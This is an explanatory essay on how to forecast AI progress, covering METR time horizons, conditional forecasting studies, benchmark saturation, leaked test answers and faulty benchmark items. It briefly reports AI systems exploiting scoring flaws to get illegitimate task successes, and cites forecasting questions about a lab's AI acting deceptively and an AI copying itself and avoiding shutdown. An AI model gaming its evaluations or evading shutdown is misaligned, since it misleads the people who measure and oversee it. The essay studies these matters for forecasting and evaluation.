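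These are a few tasks from one employer, and the pass mark is strict. A strict mark can hide progress for a long time and then make it look sudden. If a task has ten independent requirements and a system meets each one 90% of the time, it meets all ten in 35% of attempts. If it meets each one 99% of the time, that rises to 90%. Something similar has already happened with one of Epoch AI's tasks, making basic charts, which the organisation removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

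METR has also started testing less tidy work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that presents evidence on the skills AI research needs. Its full title adds that AI capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes continued exponential progress in some abilities and weaker results on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

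Benchmark trends may still be useful for long-run forecasting. In the discussion below *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, one reader points out that METR had found a similar rate of improvement on tidier and messier tasks, even though systems did worse on the messier ones. In that case, progress on real work would trail progress on the tests by a fixed amount of time. For example, if a system's time horizon on messy tasks is an eighth of its horizon on tidy ones, it is three doublings behind on the messy tasks. With horizons doubling every four months, that is a lag of one year.

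Another reader had already objected that METR's messier tasks weren't very messy. If progress is slower on truly open-ended work, the delay will keep growing, and forecasts that extend the benchmark trend will be more wrong each year. METR's follow-up work also found exponential growth in other fields, but at different rates. Forecasters could settle much of this argument by predicting results on open-ended tasks and seeing whether those results improve as quickly as benchmark scores.

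### Georgetown's indices

Some researchers have looked beyond benchmarks for short-run questions with a stronger link to the long run. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University made an early attempt with its forecasting site, Foretell, which had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes the method, a simplified version of an earlier proposal by Tetlock.

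They began with three scenarios for 2025, which differed in whether tensions between the United States and China had risen and whether the AI industry was booming. They broke each scenario into trends that would come before it, such as growing commercial investment in AI research. For each trend, they found things to count. They measured investment by the revenue of big technology companies, fundraising by private ones and job advertisements for machine-learning staff, rather than by benchmark scores.

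Forecasters then predicted each number, and the researchers compared the prediction with an extension of the past trend:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection from past data) / width of the projection's 95% interval

Dividing the crowd's departure from the projection by the width of the interval allows for how erratic a series has been. For 2021 the crowd expected trade between the United States and China to be $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 0.9 interval widths toward less trade. Averaging this with the figures for visas, public opinion and military flights gave 0.6 for rising tensions. The commercial investment measures averaged 0.2.

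The crowd's forecasts favoured the two scenarios with rising tensions, and the small departure for investment slightly favoured the one in which AI also boomed. Page and colleagues didn't combine the trends into a probability for each scenario, because with so few measures the result would have depended too much on which ones they chose and how they weighted them. Giving trade half the weight and military flights a tenth would have raised the figure for tensions alone from 0.6 to 0.8.

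The method also depends on the crowd being right when it departs from the trend. CSET's *Crowd performance analysis* looked at the first 16 of these questions to resolve and found early signs that forecasters could spot when outcomes would depart from the trend. The trade forecast is a counterexample, because US Census Bureau figures later put 2021 trade at more than $650 billion, close to the projection the crowd had rejected.

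In *Forecasting the Future of the DOD-Silicon Valley Relationship*, CSET used the same approach to examine a dispute between experts. Foretell became part of the INFER forecasting site in January 2022, so the original project ended well before its 2025 scenarios came due.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute went further by measuring how much each short-run question mattered to the people answering it. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remaining) by 2100, then asked which earlier events with at least a 10% chance of happening would change that probability most. They offered $1,000 to anyone who suggested one of the best questions.

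The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and around 20 minutes on each question in a smaller set that the researchers chose. For every event, the superforecasters gave its probability and the probability of extinction if it happened.

The researchers used these answers to calculate the value of information, which is the average change in a person's belief about extinction, weighted by the chance of each answer, as a percentage of the change that learning the truth would cause. By the same measure, learning whether an event happened removes 3% of the uncertainty between the views for the invented event above with probabilities of 70% and 50%, and 21% for the one with 60% and 10%.

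The team compared its questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). The most informative question overall, about whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people, followed by a weak global response, by 2050, removed 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. A question about whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, would double every two years removed 1.7%. The best of the popular questions removed less than 0.3%.

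These figures depend heavily on one superforecaster's answers. The top question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from using their money, voting, travelling or going online. It averaged 3.6%, but that superforecaster's answers gave 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Leaving out those answers would reduce the overall advantage from nine times to about six. The study shows that popular questions can be uninformative, but it didn't compare its questions with ordinary benchmark questions, so it doesn't show that benchmark questions are the least informative kind.

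Eleven experts who were more worried about AI answered some of the same questions, so Bayes' rule can be applied to two real groups. The last two columns of the table start from even odds between the groups and use each group's average probability on each question.

| Event by 2030 | Experts | Superforecasters | Belief in the experts' view if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a costly incident, specialists conclude that a leading lab's AI acted deceptively | 66% | 32% | 67% | 33% |
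| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or the internet | 37% | 16% | 70% | 43% |
| An AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | 57% | 43% | 57% | 43% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 17% | 33% | 34% | 55% |

The Turing test question is the closest of the four to a benchmark, and it would separate the groups least if it resolved yes. The deception question is more useful because either answer would clearly favour one group. But only about five experts answered each question, so one unusual answer could change any row.

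In the revenue row, superforecasters said that such growth would raise their estimate of extinction risk about two and a half times on average, yet the more worried experts thought the growth less likely than superforecasters did. If it happens, superforecasters will have a reason to worry more, but the experts' forecasts will have been less accurate. Using a short-run result to judge the risk is therefore different from using it to judge whose forecasts to trust.

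All these numbers are people's forecasts of how they would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check whether they do when the questions begin to resolve in 2030. The method also takes a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews needed to produce a few good questions. The institute has since put four of the most informative ones to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where users also forecast extinction on the assumption that each event does or doesn't happen.

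### How much of the disagreement can be settled by 2030?

A related study by the institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 22 people from two camps. The worried camp, made up of experts, gave a median 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical camp, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two camps spent weeks discussing their reasons and looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes the underlying method as asking everyone many conditional questions about the same final outcome, then comparing which events matter to each person's forecast.

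One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A capability test would help answer this question, so such tests can bear on long-run disagreements when they measure something both sides consider important. But the participants' answers implied that learning the result would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between the two sides by only about one point.

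There were few participants, and the organisers had chosen them because they disagreed strongly. People with more moderate views might learn more from the same result. Even so, the two groups had searched for the most informative short-run questions they could find, and they still expected to disagree almost as much in 2030. Much of their disagreement was about what would happen after AI became very capable. Their estimates were closer for a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, which the sceptics thought had a 30% chance of happening and the worried experts 40%.

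### Measuring whether progress is speeding up

A change in the speed of benchmark progress may distinguish between long-run views better than any single score. People who expect AI to automate AI research predict that progress will accelerate as that happens, while those who expect other obstacles to hold research back predict a much smaller change. The two groups could agree about next year's scores and still disagree about whether the yearly gain will double.

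METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence about long-run AI progress. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research. Mowshowitz writes that the report persuaded many people to expect powerful AI sooner, though he gives no number. A measure of acceleration would plausibly change more minds than another record benchmark score.

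Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The estimate concerns well-specified tasks. Someone who doubts that such tasks represent real research could accept that progress on them has doubled and still expect research as a whole to speed up much less.

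## What happens when a benchmark saturates before the question closes?

A benchmark saturates when the best AI systems get so close to the highest usable score that the test no longer separates them. If this happens before a question about the benchmark closes, the question loses most of its value. The highest usable score is often below 100%, because some problems have wrong answer keys or unfair grading.

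A benchmark can saturate before a short-run question about it closes. The record score on FrontierMath was 2% until December 2024 and about 41% at the end of 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest problems, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The earlier scores are for an easier set, so the rise was steeper than the figures suggest. The hardest set originally had 50 problems, and at that size about one would remain unsolved. The same model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the visual puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2.

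### Less room for forecasters to disagree

Suppose a test has 500 tasks, and two forecasters disagree about how much a system will improve over the coming year. One expects its odds of success (successes divided by failures) to double, and the other expects them to grow tenfold. The scores they predict depend on the current record.

| Record now | Cautious forecast | Bold forecast | Gap, in tasks |
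|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57.1% | 87.0% | 149 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 98.9% | 21 |
| 97% | 98.5% | 99.7% | 6 |

The two people disagree about AI by the same amount in every row, but in the last row their forecasts differ by only six tasks. If ten of the 500 tasks have faulty answers, those faults could affect the result more than a fivefold difference in expected progress.

Even a test with no faults contains only a sample of the tasks its designers could have chosen. The standard error from this is

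standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For 90% on 500 tasks it is 1.34 points, so the 95% margin is about 2.6 points either way, or 13 tasks. In the middle of the scale the margin is wider, at 4.4 points for a score of 50%, but there it matters less because the forecasts are much further apart. At 97% the margin is 1.5 points, which is more than the whole gap between the cautious and bold forecasts.

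The designers' choice of tasks matters most for questions with a threshold, such as whether any system will score above 90%. A system that could solve 89% of all tasks of this kind has about a one-in-four chance of passing on a particular set of 500, and a system that could solve 91% has about a one-in-five chance of failing. A forecaster could therefore judge the state of AI correctly and still get the answer wrong.

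State-of-the-art questions add an upward bias because only the highest score counts. If five systems could each solve 90% of such tasks and their errors were independent, the best of the five would score about 91.6% on average. The real effect is smaller because systems tend to fail on the same tasks, but a record can still gradually rise just because more companies have taken the test.

MMLU has been saturated since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 88.7% in the middle of that year, OpenAI reported about 92% for its o1 model in September, and the top published scores have barely moved since. The test has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error is only half a point. The choice of method can affect scores much more. In December 2023, Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra when the model sampled 32 answers to each question, and 83.7% with the usual method.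 That 6.3-point gap is larger than the whole range of leading scores since mid-2024.

In late 2024, a forecaster could have predicted that the MMLU record would be 92% a year later, been nearly right, and learned almost nothing about AI. Meanwhile, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33% in August 2024 to 81% at the end of 2025.

### A ceiling that forecasters missed

RE-Bench's highest possible average score is about 1.82, because some of its tasks are scored on a program's speed or the share of problems solved, and both have limits. This ceiling is easier to overlook because systems can score above 1, the mark for a human expert.

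Respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey who forecast results above the ceiling of 1.82 had no visible effect on the median, but they would have lost points under a log score. A forecaster who puts 20% of the probability above the ceiling has only 80% left for results that can happen. Whatever the result, that forecaster scores 0.22 points lower (ln(0.8) ≈ −0.22) than someone whose curve has the same shape below 1.82 but includes nothing above it. The second forecaster can gain this advantage by knowing more about how the test works, without knowing more about AI.

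### How the METR suite ran short of long tasks

The METR time horizon has no maximum, because researchers can always add longer tasks, but writing such tasks takes a lot of work, and researchers have to pay people to spend days on them. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called the new suite "nearly saturated".

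The trouble arises because METR calculates the figure from the point where a fitted curve crosses 50%. For a system with a one-hour horizon, the suite has many shorter tasks, on which the system usually succeeds, and many longer ones, on which it usually fails. Together, these results determine the crossing point fairly well. As systems improve, the crossing point moves towards the longest tasks in the suite, leaving fewer tasks beyond it.

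Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to the end when METR measured it in February. Its 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon about 70 minutes. Under METR's curve the two are related by

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

which gives a slope β of about 0.6. With that slope, the curve implies a success rate of about 37% on a 30-hour task, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR therefore had no tasks so hard that Opus 4.6 would almost always fail, and the right-hand side of the curve was largely extrapolation.

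METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random sample of its tasks and results, with some repeated and others left out, and fits the curve again. If a draw leaves out several tasks that the system failed, the new curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task. This is why the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours, a little under half the estimate, to 66 hours, five and a half times the estimate.

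Adding more long tasks does make the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval was 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite and 2.3 times on the new one. But METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 only about three weeks after announcing the larger suite, and most of the added precision was gone. METR (2026) had warned in January that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

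The lengths of the long tasks are also doubtful, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate, for example because a system had exploited a flaw in the scoring. With so few long tasks, how strict the reviewers are can affect the horizon.

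### What the modelling choices change

In March 2026, METR (2026) recalculated its time horizon estimates under other reasonable assumptions. The choice of assumptions mattered most for Opus 4.6, the system closest to saturating the task suite.

| Assumption | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counts as a success | about 9 h |
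| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
| Public tasks left out and task lengths corrected | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving a system extra successes lowers its 50% horizon by a quarter because of how the logistic curve is fitted. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems sometimes fail them, and a failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success carries a heavy penalty. Flattening the whole curve reduces the penalty, but a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without the easy failures, the curve can be steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon rises, from about 70 minutes to more than two hours.

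The result without public tasks shows how much a few tasks can matter. METR has published about 15% of its suite, including all five RE-Bench tasks it uses. On four of those five, Opus 4.5 succeeded in half its attempts or fewer, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. These tasks account for most of the nearly five-hour difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks Opus 4.6 is simply good at this type of work. If so, the 12-hour figure is legitimate, but it depends heavily on a few similar tasks.

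Errors in task lengths matter because the longest tasks in any list are disproportionately ones whose length someone overestimated. METR found that about 80% of human attempts took within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. To estimate the effect on the horizon, it added more error to the lengths, measured how far the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to no error. The reduction of about a third in the table is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out anything between no reduction and 60%.

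METR's alternatives mostly lower the 50% horizon, but other corrections would raise it. ErnestScribbler (2026) pointed out in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that METR averages only the times of people who finish a task. Accounting for those who give up increases the estimated human task times and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Both the direction and the size of the total error are therefore uncertain.

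The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, because an error that scales all horizons equally doesn't change the growth rate. The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR enlarged its suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because estimates for older models went down and those for recent ones went up.

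Equal steps in the time horizon may not be equally hard, even well away from the end of the suite. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30, then rose steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who extrapolates past doublings could mistake an easy stretch of the scale for fast progress.

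### Questions that close on 31 December 2026

Forecasts made in January 2026 soon ran into these limits. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that she had given an 80% chance that the 50% horizon would be above about 15 hours at the end of the year. METR said its suite was unreliable above 16 hours, so it could have published a trustworthy result from that suite only if her forecast had been much too high.

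METR has since extended its measurements to much longer tasks, in an update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November. Faisal (2026), citing *The Information*, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours and the trend continues from GPT-6 Astra's release in early September, a system released at the end of December would have a horizon of about 85 hours.

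That would be well above Cotra's January median of 24 hours and close to the 100 hours or more she expected by March. But METR was using a different set of tasks when she made the January forecast, and changing the tasks can greatly change an AI system's measured horizon even if the system stays the same. When METR moved from its first suite to the enlarged one, GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. A question about whether GPT-5 had passed three hours would have resolved no on the first suite and yes on the second.

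Saturation matters more at higher thresholds. A question about whether any system passed 16 hours in 2026 can probably resolve yes without much argument. At 48 or 100 hours, the answer may depend on which suite the criteria name and how METR fits the curve. A system released in the second half of December may also have no figure by the 31st, because METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a system and doesn't measure every release.

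Questions about the 80% horizon are somewhat safer, because that horizon is shorter and the suite has more tasks around it. They are still sensitive to the curve, and METR found that reasonable alternatives could raise recent systems' 80% horizons by up to 100%. In LEAP's spring survey, the superforecasters' median and the public's were half an hour apart. Because the measure is nearly saturated, that gap is far too small to show which group understood AI better, though a result of around 10 hours would still show that both medians were too low.

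### Can forecasters simply predict saturation?

Forecasters can predict saturation like any other event, though this doesn't make it harmless. Someone who said in 2024 that AI would solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems within two years deserves credit for a bold forecast. How quickly a hard test saturates is evidence about AI progress, and people with different long-run views might well have disagreed about how quickly it would happen.

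This works best when a question asks for the date on which a score passes some mark. Most benchmark questions instead ask for the score on a fixed date. If one forecaster expects a test to saturate in February and another expects it to saturate in November, both will predict about the same score for 31 December. The result then can't show who was right about the speed of progress, even if the question was written to find that out.

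Questions that ask when a model will reach a given score become less informative near the top of the scale. OpenAI's models passed 90% on MMLU in 2024, and predicting that date required a judgment about AI progress. The date a model passes 95% may depend mainly on how many answers in the key are wrong. The threshold therefore has to be well below the highest meaningful score, which question writers may not know when a test is new. Each threshold also provides only one date, after which forecasters need a harder test to learn more.

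Saturated questions can also make forecasters look more skilled than they are. Suppose a tournament has ten yes-or-no questions, and five are about whether scores already near the ceiling will pass easily reachable marks just above the current record. Everyone forecasts 97%, all five resolve yes, and each earns a Brier score of 0.0009. On the other five, the forecasters do no better than if they had said 50%, which would score 0.25 each. Their average over the ten questions is about 0.125, which looks like skill. This problem affects comparisons between one year's average and another's, but not comparisons of forecasters on the same questions.

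The time horizon is harder to handle in this way because its scale has no visible ceiling. Forecasters can see from a score of 98% that little room remains, but to see whether a horizon of 12 hours is near the limit of what the benchmark can measure, they have to check the confidence interval and the lengths of the tasks. In January 2026, a forecaster had to predict both how fast AI would improve and whether METR would finish writing longer tasks before the year ended.

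## What happens when test answers leak or test items are wrong?

A benchmark question can resolve correctly under its rules even when the score that settles it is a poor measure of AI ability. AI Digest resolved its SWE-bench Verified question at 80.9%, the best eligible score at the end of 2025, which was correct under the survey's criteria. Less than eight weeks later, OpenAI, which had created the test, reported that many of its hardest problems rejected correct solutions and that leading models had been trained on some of the answers. Leaked answers can only raise a score, while faulty problems can lower it by rejecting correct solutions or raise it by accepting incorrect ones.

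### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

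In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the repair. One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working solution that names the function differently fails. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one repair fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, but the description covers only one of them. The remaining seven problems had other faults.

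Three developers independently reviewed every problem when OpenAI created the test in 2024 and still missed these faults. The 59.4% rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were those o3 didn't pass consistently. A system can evidently pass the other 362, since o3 did so consistently.

Some of those 362 could still have the opposite fault and accept bad solutions. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed AI solutions that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected many of them. But maintainers also reject code for reasons such as style, so the number of rejections is not the number of wrong solutions.

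According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably, while OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 problems and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Leaving out 16 problems could change a score by up to 3.2 points, but for GPT-5 Mini the difference was only 0.1.

### Is 83.6% a ceiling?

If no system could pass any of the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be

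(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The record of 80.9% was 13 or 14 problems below that, so on this reading the best system of 2025 had almost no room to improve its score.

But systems can pass faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Before the audit, Epoch AI had counted 87% of the problems as solved by at least one model. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. By September, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 97%, on *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by the outside evaluator Vals AI. That is 485 of the 500 problems, so Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones, even if it passed every sound one.

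A system can sometimes guess what a narrow test requires, because programmers on a project tend to name things in similar ways. It can also remember what the test requires. For example, the tests for one problem from Django, a tool for building websites, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly call for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had learned information from Django's release notes. OpenAI's reviewers may also have judged some problems too harshly. The 83.6% figure is therefore roughly what a system would score if it solved every sound problem and never guessed or remembered what a faulty test required.

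The difficulty of the tasks was probably still limiting systems' scores at the end of 2025. In Vals AI's results, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 88% of the tasks that take less than 15 minutes but only 40% of those that take one to four hours. The later GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97% of the shorter tasks and 98% of the longer ones. If faulty tests had caused most of Opus 4.5's failures, its success rate would not have fallen so steeply on the longer tasks, unless those tasks were much more likely to have faulty tests.

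Uncertainty about the ceiling also affects estimates derived from the score. In the discussion of *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, one commenter described a method for estimating a time horizon from a SWE-bench Verified score. It gave a 50% horizon of 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%, and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%. The commenter had never published the method because they didn't know where scores would level off, so the horizons "could really be anything".

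### Detecting leaked answers

OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each problem, GPT-5 was given the description, the original human repair and the tests, and it had 15 turns to elicit details that could have come only from the other model's training. A second model graded the replies for signs of contamination, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the strongest examples that the company published.

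All three models reproduced memorized material from the test. When given part of one description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that Django's developers had added. Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of another repair, including its line numbers, after GPT-5 supplied only the problem's identifier.

The example from Opus 4.5 is weaker because the several lines of code that the model quoted word for word were lines the repair had deleted, and these are in the code given to any system attempting the problem. The projects are also open source and many companies train on them, so a model can reproduce a project's old code without having been trained on the answer.

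OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. Anthropic tried to measure the effect for Mythos Preview. A Claude model compared each solution with the original fix and estimated the probability that the solution came from memory. The model counted copied comments as evidence, but not similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed the suspicious problems and recalculated the scores.

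At Anthropic's reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench tests. Mythos Preview had led Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, and its lead shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of the three tests. This is good evidence that memorisation doesn't explain most of the lead, but weaker evidence about Mythos Preview's 93.9% score, because leaks may have raised both models' scores. Anthropic acknowledged that its results were consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems, and it called detecting memorisation "inherently approximate".

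A company can search its own training data for leaked test items, but outsiders cannot. Anthropic found that its data contained most of the questions and answers from CharXiv Reasoning, a test about scientific charts. It then changed 100 items so that they had different answers but were about as hard. Mythos Preview and two competitors' models all scored higher on the changed versions than on the originals, so the leak probably did little to raise their scores. Finding a test in the training data therefore does not prove that a score is inflated.

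Outsiders can compare old and new editions of the same exam. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, did this with the AIME, an American school mathematics contest with 30 new problems each year. They compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 contests and used human results to adjust for any change in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points (three to six problems) higher on the 2024 contest than expected after this adjustment. One, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher.

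The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data. That supports the contamination explanation, though the method assumes that a year that was easier for people was easier for machines by the same amount. New contests can also be contaminated. Balunovic and colleagues found eight of the 2025 AIME problems online in a similar form, although most were easy and made little difference to the results.

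### What becomes of the 88% forecast?

AI Digest scored the survey's median forecast of 88% before OpenAI published its audit. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* called progress on the test "surprisingly slow", citing the survey and the *AI 2027* scenario, which had predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the record was 74.5%.

Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because it put the error rate at only 5% to 10%. That range came from an earlier check, in which Epoch AI reviewed 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems could solve and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. At that 35% rate, about 48 of the 138 problems in OpenAI's audit would have been faulty, but OpenAI found 82. OpenAI's figure was higher partly because it audited more problems, but mainly because it found faults in a larger share of them.

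The audit makes slow progress a less convincing explanation for the year-end result. It does less to explain the mid-year result, when the record was still nine points below 83.6%. The size of the correction to the final score depends on how many faulty problems the record-holder passed and how one treats them. For illustration, the table assumes the record-holder passed 31, the number OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2.

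| Treatment of the faulty problems | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| Leave the score alone | 80.9% |
| Count the 31 passes as failures | 74.7% |
| Remove those 31 problems from the test | 79.6% |
| Remove all 82 faulty problems | 89.4% |

Removing all the faulty problems makes the 88% forecast look slightly too low, while counting the 31 passes as failures makes it look more than 13 points too high. The second correction would also have changed the winning answer on the Manifold market *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* from the range starting at 75% to the one below it.

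The original grades should still stand. Respondents were predicting the published score, and anyone who suspected that the test was faulty could have lowered their forecast. Rescoring the question would penalise those people for being right. But the seven-point miss is poor evidence that respondents expected too much of AI. For example, the AI Futures Project reports that Jonas Vollmer's weakest forecast relative to other respondents was on this question. He should be cautious about concluding from it that he overestimates progress in coding.

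### FrontierMath's errors and OpenAI's access

On FrontierMath, a forecast of 40% looked almost perfect against a result of 40.7%, but that result came from a faulty test. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, had estimated from a second review of a random sample that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) puts this share at 7% for the original release and reports that staff knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

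The actual error rate was far higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, all models' scores rose and their ranking stayed broadly similar. Systems at the end of 2025 were therefore probably better at this kind of mathematics than the published score of 40.7% suggests, and the median respondent, who closely matched that score, probably underestimated them.

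The errors also weaken an earlier estimate of the limits of AI in mathematics. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that models had solved 57% of the main set of problems at least once and estimated that repeated attempts by the same models would not raise this above 70%. After allowing a further 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach. Since the error rate was 42%, some of those problems may have been unanswerable rather than too hard.

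FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, which should prevent accidental leaks, but OpenAI had most of the answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has all the problem statements and the solutions to all but a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement in December 2024. Epoch AI did not explain who had access to the answers until January 2025.

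OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. In The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed the company had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's access to the problems inflated o3's score, but if it did, most survey respondents had too high a starting point, because they answered after the o3 announcement.

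### Faults in SWE-bench Pro

In its February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic programming tasks. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported a check of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task, for example, is to let people register on a website without an email address, but both of its tests supply an address. In another task, the tests copy a bug in the original project, so a system has to give the wrong answer to pass. A commenter later audited the whole set and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

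In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer inspection. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of these broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall. The gap of 49 between the reviews suggests that whether a task is broken is partly a matter of judgement.

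Leading models had already reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 23.3% eight months earlier, but the best possible score would be about 70% if broken tasks were impossible to pass. A score of 80.3% means 587 tasks passed, so they must have passed at least 56 broken ones by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. But the agents found only about 30 tasks with that fault, and the engineers considered it the main fault in only about 69, so models must also have passed some tasks that were broken in other ways.

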